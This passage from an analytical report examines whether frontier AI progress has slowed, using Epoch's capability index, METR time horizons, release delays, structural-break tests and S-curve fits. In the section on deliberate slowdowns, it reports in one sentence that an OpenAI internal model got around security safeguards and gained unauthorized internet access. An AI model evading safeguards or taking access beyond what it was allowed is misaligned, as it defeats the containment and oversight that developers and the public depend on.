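The flat year doesn't seem to be a quirk of the ECI, because METR's time horizons for GPT-4, its November 2023 version and Claude 3 Opus are all about four minutes. An observer in early 2024 didn't have the ECI, but could fairly have said that no released model was clearly better than GPT-4.

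The observer could also have suspected a slowdown. The 90% intervals run from 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4 and from 122.1 to 128.9 for Claude 3 Opus. If the errors are independent, the 90% interval for the change runs from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 6. Models without reasoning improved by an average of 6 points a year, a pace that would have added 5.8 points, barely inside that range. The released frontier was therefore probably moving more slowly than this average.

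The conclusion that the methods had run out would have been much harder to justify. GPT-4 had started far ahead of its rivals. Google's PaLM 2-L, released two months later, scored 114.7. Anthropic's best listed score rose by 7 points between July 2023 and February 2024, but most of that rise only closed the gap with GPT-4. If one model is about a year ahead and its developer doesn't release a successor, the record can stay flat for a year while every rival improves quickly. So the flat line depended heavily on OpenAI's release schedule. But the rivals' gains don't prove that the frontier could have moved, because catching up may be easier than setting a new record.

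Later releases were evidence against the idea that existing methods were exhausted. The best score among models without reasoning rose by 11.1 points in the year after Claude 3 Opus. o1-mini's jump is weaker evidence because it was a reasoning model, so the jump might only show that a new approach had replaced a stalled one. Nobody could have known this in February 2024, when a fair conclusion would have been that the released frontier had hardly moved for a year and that the cause was unclear.

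### Why GPT-5 disappointed people

GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, 24 points above GPT-4 but only 3 above o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. Its name suggested a comparison with GPT-4, but nine other models had held the record in between. When GPT-5 came out, o3-pro was already public and had achieved about 90% of GPT-5's gain over GPT-4.

Whether GPT-5 fell behind a pace of 14 points a year depends on which earlier model it is compared with. At that pace, scores would have risen 4.3 points in the time since o3, but GPT-5 scored only 2.9 points higher than o3. In the time since o3-pro, which held the previous record, scores would have risen 2.2 points, and GPT-5 scored 2.5 points higher than o3-pro. Neither difference means much, because the interval around o3's score is more than 3 points wide.

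Some of the disappointment came from people who had expected progress to accelerate. In *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) reported that METR had measured GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, up from 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, the previous record-holder. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was 25 minutes, up from 20. One commenter called this strong evidence against the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario, which reached four hours by the end of the year. Another noted that the scenario required a score of 85% on a coding benchmark by the end of August, when the best so far was about 75%. Both were comparing GPT-5 with a steep forecast, but its 50% horizon was still about a quarter longer than that of Grok 4, released a month earlier.

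According to a comment in *tdko's Shortform*, ChatGPT had a router that sent each prompt to GPT-5 either with or without reasoning. Many users may therefore have judged GPT-5 largely by the version without reasoning.

The releases that followed showed no plateau. By 11 December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro had raised the ECI record by another 5.1 points, about what the 14-point pace implies. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 reached a METR time horizon of about five hours, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve. On METR's newer tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes, so the best horizon grew roughly 3.4-fold in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, is well above GPT-5's 214 minutes.

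Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March considered that forecast much too conservative.

The commenter who doubted *AI 2027* was still right on the narrower point, since the best 80% time horizon in February 2026 was just over an hour, far short of four hours. GPT-5 was good evidence against the fastest forecasts, but it gave little reason to think progress had stopped.

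### Delays between training and a published score

After training a model, a company tests it, decides whether to release it and prepares the launch. Outside testers then need access and time to run their tasks and check the results. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 but didn't add the result to its public page until 8 May. Anyone who read the page in April would have missed a model with an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours.

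The delay varies widely. The table compares the release dates in Epoch AI's data with the dates in METR's list of updates.

| Model | Released | Added by METR | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 days |
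| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 55 days |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 36 days |

Gemini 3 Pro set an ECI record on the day of its release, but METR's page lacked it for eleven weeks. A flat stretch of two or three months at the right-hand end of METR's chart is weak evidence of a slowdown, at least until METR has caught up. Analysts should also plot scores by release date, because plotting them by publication date would put Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 on consecutive days in February and show a quiet winter followed by a burst of new results.

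Leaving a model out of the data doesn't always hide progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro briefly held the ECI record in spring 2025, but when METR eventually tested a later version, its time horizon was 39 minutes, compared with about 90 for o3, so adding it didn't raise METR's frontier.

Older models can also disappear from a series. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, it calculated new horizons for only 14 of the 33 models in the earlier series. METR (2026) explains that some were no longer publicly available and that others would have needed major changes to the software that connects them to tools. Having fewer early models makes estimates of the earlier pace less certain, and therefore any claim that the pace has changed.

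A constant delay moves the whole curve to the right and leaves its slope alone. Only a changing delay affects the apparent pace. Suppose ability inside the companies grows at g points a year, and ℓ is the delay before the public gets a model. Public scores then grow at

g × (1 − dℓ/dt)

If the delay grows from two months to five over a year, dℓ/dt is 0.25, and a true pace of 14 points a year looks like 10.5 in public releases. If the delay then stays at five months, the public pace returns to 14. The public series is flat only if the delay grows by one day every day.

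### Slowing down on purpose

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays on 30 November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the industry needs to slow down enough to handle AI's risks safely. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage that matters most for a chart: "we recently paused the general release of new frontier models". The pause is to last until Anthropic has improved its misuse classifiers, programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm. Anthropic had also restricted its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

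Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

These decisions affect public scores at different times. A pause in releases hides models that already exist, so Anthropic's public scores stop rising at once. If the pause lasted three months and Anthropic's models kept improving by 14 points a year, the gap between its best internal and public scores would widen by 3.5 points. The delay in training postpones the next model, so it would affect public scores only months later, around when that model would have come out. Its effect on progress depends on what happens to the inputs during the delay.

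A six-week gap between releases could mean much less than six weeks of lost progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The estimate is a forecast from a model of future AI development, but it shows why a gap between releases is a poor measure of how much progress slowed.

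A pause by one company wouldn't keep the ECI record flat for long, since a rival could break it. Anthropic similarly argued in June that a pause by a single lab would change who leads the field (Quartz, 2026). But other companies may slow down too. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access. If the leading companies all held back in early 2027, the ECI record could stay flat for months even with no technical obstacle to progress.

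If companies slow the development of their models as well as their release, the slowdown is real even though it is voluntary. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and adds that progress "will still seem fast". If companies did this, an analyst would be right to report a slowdown, but would need other evidence to claim that current methods were reaching their limits.

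### What would count as evidence of hidden progress

Anyone can answer a claim of a plateau by saying that companies have better unreleased models. Company insiders know more about this than outsiders, but they also have an interest in the answer. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes a smooth rise in ability behind the swings in public opinion. That description fits the ECI since September 2024 much better than it fits the year after GPT-4. Even long company reports don't remove this conflict of interest. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

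A company that really had stalled could use the same secrecy to hide it, by describing a disappointing model as one it was holding back out of caution. According to Quartz, Anthropic itself has said that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, so outsiders can't easily confirm that a company has paused, or why. There is little reason to suspect Anthropic of this in November 2026, since Claude Fable 5.2 had set an ECI record three weeks before the announcement.

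Dated results from outside testers with access to internal models would be better evidence than a company's own claims. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. But outsiders learn little from such access when the company redacts the most informative evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's study of Anthropic's research. Testers could avoid much of this problem by giving the best internal model the same private tasks every quarter and publishing only the date and the score.

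A result that outsiders can check would also help. In late November there were rumors that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption, and Nolan noted that the company hadn't confirmed them. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, though they withheld the methods. The announcement is much better evidence of strong unreleased models than a rumor is, but a single discovery can't show how fast those models are improving.

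If a pause in releases has hidden steady progress, the next model should land near the old trend line, which after six flat months means a gain of about 7 points. A gain of only 2 points would suggest that progress had also slowed inside the company, unless the company was still holding back its best model.

Companies that are not pausing can provide evidence earlier. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on the ECI, a level that OpenAI had passed a little over four months before. If the leaders were only withholding their models, followers like Moonshot should keep improving and, within several months, pass the record that had stopped rising. If the followers also stopped near the same score, a shared technical limit would be more likely but not certain, because followers may learn partly from the leaders' public models and stall when those stop improving.

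If progress has continued in unreleased models, their lead over public models must keep growing while the public record stays flat. At 14 points a year, the lead would grow by 3.5 points in three months, which is easy to believe, and by 14 points in a year. After two years it would be 28 points, more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and several competing companies would all have to be keeping models that good off the market.

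## How much data it takes to detect a change of pace

Even with a sound test and a complete list of models, an apparent change of pace may be due to chance. Scores scatter around any trend, and only a few frontier models come out each year, so a real slowdown can stay hidden for months and steady progress can look uneven. An analyst can calculate in advance how long it will take to tell the two apart, based on the size of the change, the amount of noise and the number of models.

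### Where the noise comes from

The questions on a test are a sample of all those it could have asked. If a model would answer a share p of all such questions correctly, its score on n of them has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model's true rate of correct answers is 80%, its score on a 500-question test has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so about 95% of such tests would give a score between 76.5% and 83.5%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

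Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of this error, because an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores. Suppose an old model scores 80% and a new one 83%. If they took separate tests of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference would be 2.5 points. Suppose instead that they took the same 500-question test, and the new model alone answered 40 questions correctly while the old model alone answered 25. The standard error would then be 1.6 points.

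Related questions give less information than the same number of unrelated ones. METR's suite had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, or 2.9 per family. If each family has m tasks, and results within a family have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for unrelated tasks. With m = 2.9 and ρ = 0.5, 230 tasks give about as much information as 118 unrelated ones. METR allows for this by giving each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four single tasks. To calculate confidence intervals, it draws random samples of families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts at those tasks.

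Repeated runs reduce the standard error less than new tasks do. METR typically ran each model eight times on each task. If a model succeeds half the time overall and two runs on the same task have a correlation of 0.8, one run on each of 228 tasks gives a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. Eight runs on each task lower it only to 3.0.

The test setup adds errors of its own. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which pushes its 50% point towards longer tasks. Leaving out the public tasks lowered the same model's horizon from about 12 hours to about 7, mainly because of a handful of tasks it did very well on. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%.

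Finally, some models are better than the trend for their date and others are worse. Adding questions to the test doesn't remove this scatter. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points around the trend, and measurement error alone would produce a standard deviation of 1 point. Because variances add, a test with no measurement error would still leave a standard deviation of about 1.1 points.

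| Source of noise | What reduces it | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | More unrelated questions | More runs, or more models on the same test |
| Related questions | More families of questions | More questions from the same families |
| Luck in a single run | More runs, questions or models | |
| Test setup | Using one setup throughout, or averaging several | More questions or runs |
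| Models above or below the trend | More models | More questions or runs |

An error that moves every model's score by the same amount raises or lowers the whole trend without changing its slope, but a change of setup halfway through the series can make progress appear to speed up or slow down.

The 13 record-holders in Epoch AI's data from September 2024 to June 2026 scatter by about 1.2 points around their trend line. If their errors are independent, the 95% interval for the slope runs from 12.8 to 15.6 points a year. But the interval around Claude Fable 5's score implies an error of about 2 points, more than the scatter. The scatter is probably smaller because neighboring models took many of the same benchmarks and so share much of their error. Shared errors don't show up as scatter, so the true interval for the slope is probably wider.

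### Testing for a break

The simplest model of a change of pace is a line with one bend:

score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ) + error

Here t is time, τ is the date of the break, and a sets the starting level. The third term is zero until τ, so the slope is b before the break and b + c after it. A fall from 14 points a year to 7 means c is −7. Statisticians call such a change a structural break.

If the analyst knows the date in advance, the Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, applies. It compares one line through all n points with separate lines before and after the date. Let S be the sum of squared errors around the single line, and S₁ and S₂ the sums around the two separate lines. Then

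F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 4)]

F is large when the two lines fit the data much better than one. Unlike the two parts of the bent line, the separate lines don't have to meet at the break.

Many people described GPT-5 as a turning point when it came out, so its release is a reasonable date to test. For Epoch AI's 13 record-holders, the single line gives S = 14.7. Separate lines for the six models up to GPT-5 and the seven after it give 4.9 and 3.1, so F is 3.8. With this many models, F exceeds 4.26 by chance 5% of the time, so the evidence for a break falls short of the usual standard. The slope also rose, from 14 points a year up to GPT-5 to 18 after it, so the data don't point to a slowdown.

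The Quandt–Andrews test checks for a change in trend when its date is unknown. It calculates the test statistic at every candidate date and compares the largest value with a stricter threshold, because the largest of many values is often high by chance. Analysts usually exclude the first and last 15% of the data as candidate dates, since one of the two trend lines would have too few points. This is a problem for claims about AI, because the disputed slowdown has usually begun too recently to be tested.

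The Bai–Perron method can detect several breaks in a series. For each number of breaks, it finds the dates that give the smallest total squared error, then tests whether one more break improves the fit by more than chance would. It needs long series. A series of 13 models can have at most two breaks if each segment must contain at least four models.

Another approach is to choose the model with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

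BIC = n·ln(S/n) + k·ln(n)

S is now the squared error of the model being scored, and k is its number of parameters. The second term penalizes complicated models, but the penalty can be mild in a short series. In the GPT-5 example, the better fit of two lines lowers the BIC by 7.9, and their two extra parameters raise it by 5.1. Two lines therefore have the better BIC, even though the Chow test doesn't confirm a break. If the date of the break counts as a third extra parameter, that advantage almost disappears. A break "selected by BIC" has not necessarily passed a test at the 5% level.

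### Choosing the date after seeing the chart

A change of slope at a date fixed in advance is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error. If the analyst may choose any date in the middle 70% of the series, the threshold rises to about 2.95. An analyst who picks the most striking date but still uses 1.96 will find a "significant" break in about one in three series with no real change of slope. Both thresholds are approximate here, the second because it assumes a long series and predictors that don't trend over time.

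Choosing among benchmarks has the same effect. An analyst who tests ten unrelated benchmarks at a fixed date, each at the 5% significance level, has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Testing again after each release and announcing a slowdown at the first significant result also raises the false alarm rate. In the textbook case of a running average, five such tests raise it from 5% to about 14%.

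Ho and colleagues measured how often their own method gives false alarms. They simulated models' scores on many benchmarks, estimated ability from those scores, and fitted a line with one bend, estimating the date of the bend from the data. They counted an acceleration as detected when the ratio of the slope after the bend to the slope before it passed a threshold. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months, provided all models sped up.

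That is fast, but the method also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. This false alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the series. If there is a 10% chance that the pace has doubled, and the method catches 90% of real doublings, then at the 38% rate an alarm raises the chance of a doubling to only 21%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

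### Why records need special care

These tests assume that each model's error is independent of the previous one's. A running maximum, the usual way to build a frontier series, violates that assumption.

Suppose a new model comes out every two months and true ability rises by 14 points a year, or 2.3 points per model. One model scores 4 points too high by luck. The next scores at its true ability, which is 1.7 points below the record, so a chart of record scores leaves it out. The one after that beats the record by 0.7 points. Because of one lucky score, the chart shows a gain of only 0.7 points in four months, which looks like a plateau, although true ability rose by 4.7 points.

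Carrying the record forward each day makes the problem worse if the analyst treats every day as a new observation. The period from September 2024 to June 2026 has 636 daily values but only 13 record-setting models. If those 13 models contain all the information, a standard error calculated from the daily values is about seven times too small.

A safer method is to simulate the whole procedure. The analyst generates thousands of histories in which ability rises steadily, adds realistic errors and release dates, keeps only the record-setting results and searches each history for the best break. The break found in the real data is significant at the 5% level if its test statistic exceeds 95% of the simulated ones. Including every major release, not just those that set records, also helps, because a complete plateau produces no new records.

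### How long a halving would take to detect

Suppose the ECI frontier slows from 14 points a year to 7. Suppose also that six frontier models come out each year at regular intervals, and that their scores scatter around the trend by 1.5 points, with independent errors. An analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting the change with a two-sided test at the 5% level.

After T years, a model on the new path is on average 7T points below the old line, which is 1.75 points after three months and 3.5 after six. To have an 80% chance of passing a threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the change must be z = 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. If the date of the change is unknown, the threshold rises to 2.95, so z = 2.95 + 0.84 = 3.79.

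If the analyst knows the old line exactly, both its level and its slope, the time needed is approximately

T = (3(zσ/c)² / r)^(1/3)

where σ is the scatter, c is the size of the change in slope and r is the number of models a year. For a known date, this gives (3 × 0.36 / 6)^(1/3) = 0.56 years, or about 7 months. If the analyst knows only the old slope and has to estimate the level from the new models, the 3 in the formula becomes 12 and the answer is about 11 months. The corresponding times for an unknown date are 8 and 13 months.

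| Scatter around the trend | Break date known | Break date unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 points | 5 to 8 months | 6 to 10 months |
| 1.5 points | 7 to 11 months | 8 to 13 months |
| 2.0 points | 8 to 13 months | 10 to 16 months |
| 3.0 points | 11 to 17 months | 13 to 21 months |

Halving the change has the same effect as doubling the scatter. A slowdown from 14 points a year to 10.5 would therefore take 11 to 17 months to detect if its start date were known. A complete standstill would take only 4 to 7 months.

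The formula implies that eight times as much noise makes detection take four times as long. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, the same increase made it take 4.1 times as long on average. They also found that the size of an acceleration hardly affected how long it took to detect, which the formula doesn't predict. They check whether a ratio of slopes exceeds a threshold, so their results aren't fully comparable with the formula.

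In practice the analyst also has to estimate the old slope. With 12 earlier models spread over two years, a scatter of 1.5 points, and old and new trend lines that meet at the bend, detecting the change takes about 10 months if its date is known and 12 if it isn't. With a scatter of 3 points, it takes about 20 months if the date is known and 30 if it isn't, because the old line is then uncertain too.

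A longer baseline would help. With six models a year and a scatter of 1.5 points, the standard error of the old slope is 2.2 points a year with one year of data and 0.75 with two. But a longer baseline may include an older and different pace. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes a common way to tell when AI is speeding up its own development, also requires a choice of baseline and notes that a longer one gives a more precise trend. Its proposed threshold is progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. On the ECI, that would put models about 14 points above the old line, so a single model could reveal it. If the pace instead halved for three months, models would be less than 2 points below the line.

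These times are probably somewhat too short, because they are based on the assumption that errors are independent. If each model's error had a correlation of 0.5 with the next model's, detecting a change at a known date would take roughly 10 to 16 months instead of 7 to 11.

### The change of pace in 2024

The best-documented change of pace in recent AI progress is an acceleration. Epoch AI estimated that the ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Ho and colleagues, using their own scale, found that the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, also with a break in April 2024. The increase was a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold.

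Growth in time horizons sped up too. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put their doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. But Epoch AI dated the break in the time-horizon trend to October 2024, six months later than the break in the ECI.

Epoch AI's study of April 2026 is the most thorough test of whether the change was real. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several maths benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML V2. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each:

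- a single straight line;
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest;
- a line with a single bend, if the BIC favored one;
- five smooth curves that could only be straight or bend upward, from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that shoots up to infinity at a finite date.

A more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well as a simpler one, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the early models and measured its errors on later ones, then added the next model and repeated this. The ECI test, for example, began with models released up to June 2024. The main score was the average error up to six months ahead. To test how robust each result was, Epoch AI removed single models, or a tenth of the data at a time, and checked whether a different curve scored best.

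Progress had sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index. On these measures, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, predicted best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

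With only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, the test could have missed a moderate change of pace. Suppose WeirdML had six models a year, the same scatter of 1.5 points, one year of data before the break and a year and a half after it. If the date of the break were known, the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time would be about 7 points a year. The test would probably have detected a jump from 6 to 14 points a year, but it could easily have missed one from 6 to 10.

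The study is also weaker evidence about slowdowns than about accelerations. None of its five smooth curves could bend downward, so a gradual slowdown could have shown up only as a poor fit or as a bend in the broken line. The repeated predictions reuse most of the same models, so they aren't independent evidence. Epoch AI calls its check on the winners an approximate technique rather than a formal test.

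The size of the acceleration depends heavily on GPT-4. In Epoch AI's later data, the line through the ten non-reasoning record-holders rises by 6 points a year, but without GPT-4 it rises by almost 11. GPT-4 came out nearly a year before the next record-holder and scored almost as high, so it raises the left end of the line and makes the slope shallower. The flat year was real, but the gap between 14 and 6 points a year partly reflects how early one unusually good model appeared.

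Older data weakly supports a slower pace before 2024. The ECI rose by about 7 points from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to GPT-4 a year later, half the recent rate. But the 90% interval for GPT-3.5 is 18 points wide, and Epoch AI urges caution with estimates from before 2023. The acceleration is probably real, since several measures show it, but "nearly doubled" is a rough description.

The date of the speedup is also uncertain. It is estimated as the point where the two lines cross. If the height of each line near that point is uncertain by 1 point, the gap between them is uncertain by 1.4. When the slopes differ by 7 points a year, that moves the crossing by about two and a half months, and a 95% interval would extend almost five months on either side. April 2024 is therefore barely distinguishable from September, when the first reasoning models appeared. This matters because a September break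 would fit the idea that those models caused the speedup, but in April they had not yet come out. Epoch AI adds that companies also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer over the same few months, so even an exact date would not show what caused the speedup.

### Why METR's trend is more certain than its individual horizons

METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known, although some tasks have only one or two successful human attempts and others have none. When ErnestScribbler accounted for this uncertainty, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the individual horizons changed much more.

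METR estimates that about 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, so the tasks that appear longest are probably somewhat shorter than their estimated lengths. METR's rough correction lowers the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but the right figure could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

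This error changes the slope because it affects mainly the newest models, whereas an error that affected all models equally would not. But a 30% cut is only half a doubling. Over two years, a doubling time of 4.3 months produces 5.6 doublings. Removing half a doubling leaves 5.1, which lengthens the doubling time to 4.7 months, a change of about 10%.

ErnestScribbler could not test what happens if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. Suppose this makes a long task look half as long as it should, relative to a task that appears 100 times shorter. As measured horizons grew 100-fold between those two lengths, true horizons would grow 200-fold, so the true doubling time would be about 13% shorter than the measured one. If the bias began only with tasks of several hours, the measured trend would bend downward when the best models reached those tasks, which would look like a slowdown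 even if there were none.

A single horizon estimate is a poor guide to the current pace. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the recent rate. Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally and looks at the tasks themselves. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, but it solved only four reliably. These results are strong evidence that it can do long tasks, but they can't show whether progress had slowed by a third in the preceding months.

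The whole series is much more informative. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits the tasks, the models and the trend together and gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. The interval is still too narrow, because this analysis also treats the human times as exactly known. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so its method doesn't create the exponential pattern.

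### What "no significant slowdown" means

A test may find no significant slowdown because it had too little data. The table uses the earlier example, with 12 models before the break, six per year after it, a scatter of 1.5 points and a known break date. The second column gives the chance of detecting a real fall from 14 points a year to 7. The third gives the 95% interval for the new pace if the data show no change at all.

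| Time since the break | Chance of detecting a halving | Interval for the new pace (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 10% | −7 to 35 |
| 4 months | 26% | 4 to 24 |
| 6 months | 51% | 7 to 21 |
| 8 months | 74% | 9 to 19 |
| 10 months | 90% | 10 to 18 |
| 12 months | 97% | 10 to 18 |

After four months, the test would miss a real halving of the pace about three times in four. "No significant slowdown" would accurately describe the test result, but the data would fit almost anything from a near standstill to a large acceleration. Analysts should report the interval along with the test result because it shows this range.

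On 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 came out, Epoch AI's trend stood at 162. If the pace had halved that day, a typical new record-holder would not have fallen below the 90% prediction interval for the old trend until mid-December, about six months later.

Several shapes of growth can also fit the same data. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tried four, including steady exponential growth, faster-than-exponential growth and a curve that levels off. All four fit METR's results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A good fit to either an exponential or a curve that levels off therefore doesn't show whether a slowdown has begun.

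An analyst can claim that the pace hasn't halved only if the data rule out a halving. One way to check is to calculate a one-sided 95% lower limit for the new pace and see whether it is above 7 points a year. In the example, if the pace is unchanged, the limit will be above 7 about 83% of the time after eight months and 94% after ten. Ruling out a smaller fall, from 14 to 10.5 points a year, takes longer. Even after a full year, the analyst would succeed only about 60% of the time.

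## Why fitting an S-curve rarely reveals the ceiling

METR's results fit a curve that levels off about as well as one that rises forever, so an analyst might hope that a more careful fit would decide between them. It usually can't, and the formula for the S-curve shows why. With K for the ceiling and r for the early growth rate, it is

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Long before the inflection point t₀, the 1 in the denominator makes almost no difference, and the curve nearly coincides with the exponential

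E(t) = A·e^(rt), where A = K·e^(−r·t₀)

Early data determine r, the slope on a logarithmic axis, and A, the height of the line. They don't determine the ceiling, K, because many combinations of K and the inflection point, t₀, give the same A. For example, a ceiling twice as high with an inflection point one doubling time later produces almost the same early curve.

An S-curve falls below the exponential it started on according to y/E = 1 − y/K, where y is the S-curve's value, E is the exponential's value and K is the ceiling. At 5% of the ceiling, the S-curve is 5% below the exponential. At the inflection point, where y is half of K, it is half as high as the exponential, or only one doubling below it. The table shows three time horizons, in hours, that all double every 4.3 months at first.

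| Months | No ceiling | Ceiling of 64 hours | Ceiling of 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 13 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| 17 | 16.0 | 12.8 | 8.0 |
| 22 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 10.7 |
| 26 | 64.0 | 32.0 | 12.8 |

On an S-curve with a 16-hour ceiling, the horizon is only 20% below the exponential after nine months and takes 17 months to fall one doubling behind. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, which is 2.7 doublings. One such measurement can't reliably show whether a model is still on the exponential or already at the inflection point of an S-curve.

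Small errors in y also become large errors in K. Solving the rule for K gives K = y / (1 − y/E). If the old trend predicts a horizon of 5 hours (E) and the newest model's measured horizon is 4 hours (y), the ceiling (K) is 20 hours. If the model's true horizon is 3.3 hours, the ceiling is about 10, and if it is 4.8 hours, the ceiling is 120. If it is 5 hours or more, there is no sign of a ceiling. Even if progress were exactly exponential, random errors would make the results bend slightly downward about half the time, and the fit would then give a finite ceiling.

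By contrast, an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves r unchanged but carries over in full to K.

### How fitted ceilings and peaks have held up elsewhere

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) ran about 35,000 fits on simulated data to measure how uncertain such fits are. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to within 10%, the fitted ceiling is accurate to within 20%, with 90% confidence.

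METR's data are much less accurate than that, since individual horizons are often uncertain by a factor of two. The other condition is hard to check for any trend, because you would need to know the ceiling already to tell whether the data cover half the range.

Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. After more than 15,000 fits to historical data, Modis warns in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) that a fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. To compensate, Modis fits the same data several times with different weights and keeps the highest ceiling. Even so, one of these forecasts, for the number of American Nobel laureates, was 18% too low ten years later.

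Epidemics are a useful comparison because they also grow exponentially and people want to know when the growth will stop. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model of infection and lockdown to the number of active COVID-19 cases in Spain from 1 to 29 March 2020. The model matched the data well, but its 95% interval ranged from the outbreak levelling off to continued exponential growth. It gave a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak. Cases did peak around 18 April, but Spain had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, so the 26% estimate wasn't necessarily wrong.

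Better data wouldn't have solved the problem. When Castro and colleagues generated error-free data from their own model and fitted only the growing phase, the forecasts still varied widely. Adding more data didn't always narrow the range.

Growth in cases slowed whether or not a peak was coming. Sometimes it only changed from fast exponential growth to a slower exponential. An S-curve can't represent that, so an analyst who fits one has assumed a ceiling before looking at the data. If the ECI's pace fell from 14 points a year to 7 and stayed there, an S-curve fitted during the change would wrongly predict a standstill.

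### The S-curve fitted to METR's time horizons

In its original study of time horizons, METR considered an S-curve, found an inflection point far in the future and set aside the idea of an early plateau. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues repeated the analysis with newer data and found an inflection point already in the past, on 6 June 2025.

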